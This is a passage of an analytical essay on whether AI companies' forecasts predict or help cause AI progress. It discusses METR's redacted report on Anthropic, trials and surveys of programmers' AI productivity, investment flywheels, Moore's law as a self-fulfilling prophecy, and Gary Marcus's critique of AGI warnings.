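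The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could not change METR's main conclusions, and METR was free to disclose the removals. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

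That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but secrecy leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its work, but it depends on companies for access. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the argument.

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows either basis. The wording meant that Anthropic did not have to withdraw its August judgement about existing models. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who was less cautious and thought, after reading the report and the policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold.

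Acting on an expectation is reasonable when precautions take time to prepare. But evidence from current models can't disprove an expectation about future ones, so Anthropic would need to state what it expects, and by when, for anyone to check it later.

### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures than METR. In informal polls in October 2026, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for another model a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and faster programming does not speed up a whole company by the same amount, because experiments and decisions still take time.

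Anthropic's programmers also produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI coding agents. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, the increase still implied that researchers had more than doubled their output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

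METR had good reason to distrust what programmers report about themselves. In a trial published in July 2025, it asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

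The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work. But it was small, used AI from early 2025, and tested people on code they already understood, where AI had the least to add. It therefore does not show that AI slowed most programmers down, much less that it does so now.

In August 2025 METR began a second study, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The new programmers finished tasks about 4% faster with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR (2026) thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers and tasks that benefited most from AI never entered the experiment. If a programmer will not do a task without AI, nobody can measure how long it would have taken. Programmers' belief that AI helps them, which may well be correct, can therefore keep them from testing it.

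A survey by METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. The same respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the first trial found a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But the trial is a reason to discount the survey, and METR gave its own reasons for doubting the size of the gains.

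### How a forecast can help pay for what it predicts

A company's forecast can help to cause AI progress in five steps:

1. A leader predicts that AI will soon do valuable work, such as most programming.
2. Investors who believe this give the company more money than its present sales would justify.
3. The company buys more computing power and hires more researchers.
4. It runs more experiments and trains better models.
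5. The better models make the leader's next forecast more credible, so it attracts still more money.

This is the reverse of what happened to British AI after 1973, when a pessimistic forecast helped to cut off the money.

Investors were clearly paying for expected growth by August 2026, when private share prices valued Anthropic at $1.12 trillion. But money was coming from customers too. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Todd calls this a "flywheel" because revenue pays for computing power, which is used to build better models that bring in more revenue.

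Most customers pay for what a model can do today, so their spending would sustain that cycle even if nobody believed in superintelligence. The forecasts cause only the extra progress that investors' money funds.

METR's findings also complicate the fourth step. More money for training explains part of the long-term trend but not the recent doubling, since training compute did not begin to grow faster. Investment could still matter because companies now use computing power to run AI agents that help with research. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that they use something like 10,000 times as much as members of the public do. If AI does more of the research, money for computing power pays for research work as well as bigger models.

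### Moore's law as a target

The computer chip industry went through a similar process over several decades. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, saw that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for ten years. The best chips then had about 64 components, so he expected ten doublings to bring them to about 65,000 by 1975. Chips came close to this, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

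The success of Moore's forecast in its first decade is good evidence of foresight, because few companies could have planned around a magazine article then. By the 1990s the industry was publishing roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would require. Makers of chips, machines and materials prepared for the same dates, and a company that missed them expected to fall behind. Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

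Chip companies also shared an expectation that processors' clock speeds would keep rising, but speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot. AI forecasts also differ from the chip industry's roadmaps, which specified exactly what suppliers should build by a certain date. A forecast that AGI is near mainly gives people a reason to spend money.

### Whether warnings sped up the race

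People other than company leaders also forecast AGI. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus extends his complaint about *AI 2027* to others who warned that AGI was imminent. He argues that they sped up what they feared by giving AI companies free publicity, which helped the companies get rich on a promise they had not kept. He thinks the warnings also convinced the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival, and that this partly explains Pete Hegseth's aggressive treatment of Anthropic.

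The claim is plausible, since a warning that AI will soon be extremely powerful is also a reason to invest in it. But Marcus does not estimate how much less money the companies would have raised without the warnings. Their fast-selling programming tools would have attracted investors anyway. Governments also had other reasons to want AI, including evidence that it could find flaws in software.

Marcus also approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says these people's predictions have almost all been wrong. The two complaints partly conflict, because if the warnings sped AI up, they brought its arrival closer to the dates Marcus considers absurd. His own record is also mixed. In an essay drafted in the summer of 2025, he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists except in menial work, but about a year later AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

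### Telling cause from foresight

A forecast can speed up the progress it predicts, but its accuracy cannot show whether it did. Suppose a new ability would arrive in 2032 if companies raised only the money their sales justified. A company leader predicts 2028, investors respond, and the extra money brings the ability forward to 2029. The leader is wrong by one year and a sceptic who predicted 2032 is wrong by three, even though the ability would have arrived in 2032 without the leader's forecast.

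People with no influence over AI progress were still able to forecast some of it well. Members of the public who answered the AI Digest survey in 2025 came close on several benchmarks, and their answers could not have attracted billions of dollars in investment. But they may have been predicting the effects of investments that companies had already announced, so their accuracy does not show that the money was unimportant.

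The order of events would also help. If investors' records showed that they committed money because of a leader's prediction, before customers were buying the product, the prediction probably had some effect. If they invested only after sales had risen, the product is a better explanation.

Chinese AI companies have less money and much less computing power than American ones, yet their public models are only about two to eight months behind. Part of their progress depended on huge American investments, because they also learned from the output of American models. The small gap therefore doesn't show that those investments made little difference.

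The best test of whether companies' forecasts predict progress or help cause it would be a sudden fall in funding for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a financial crisis. If AI kept improving at the same pace for several years, the forecasts would mostly have predicted progress that was going to happen anyway. If AI progress slowed soon after companies cut their spending, then investors' money was part of the cause of the earlier progress, and so were any forecasts that persuaded them to invest.
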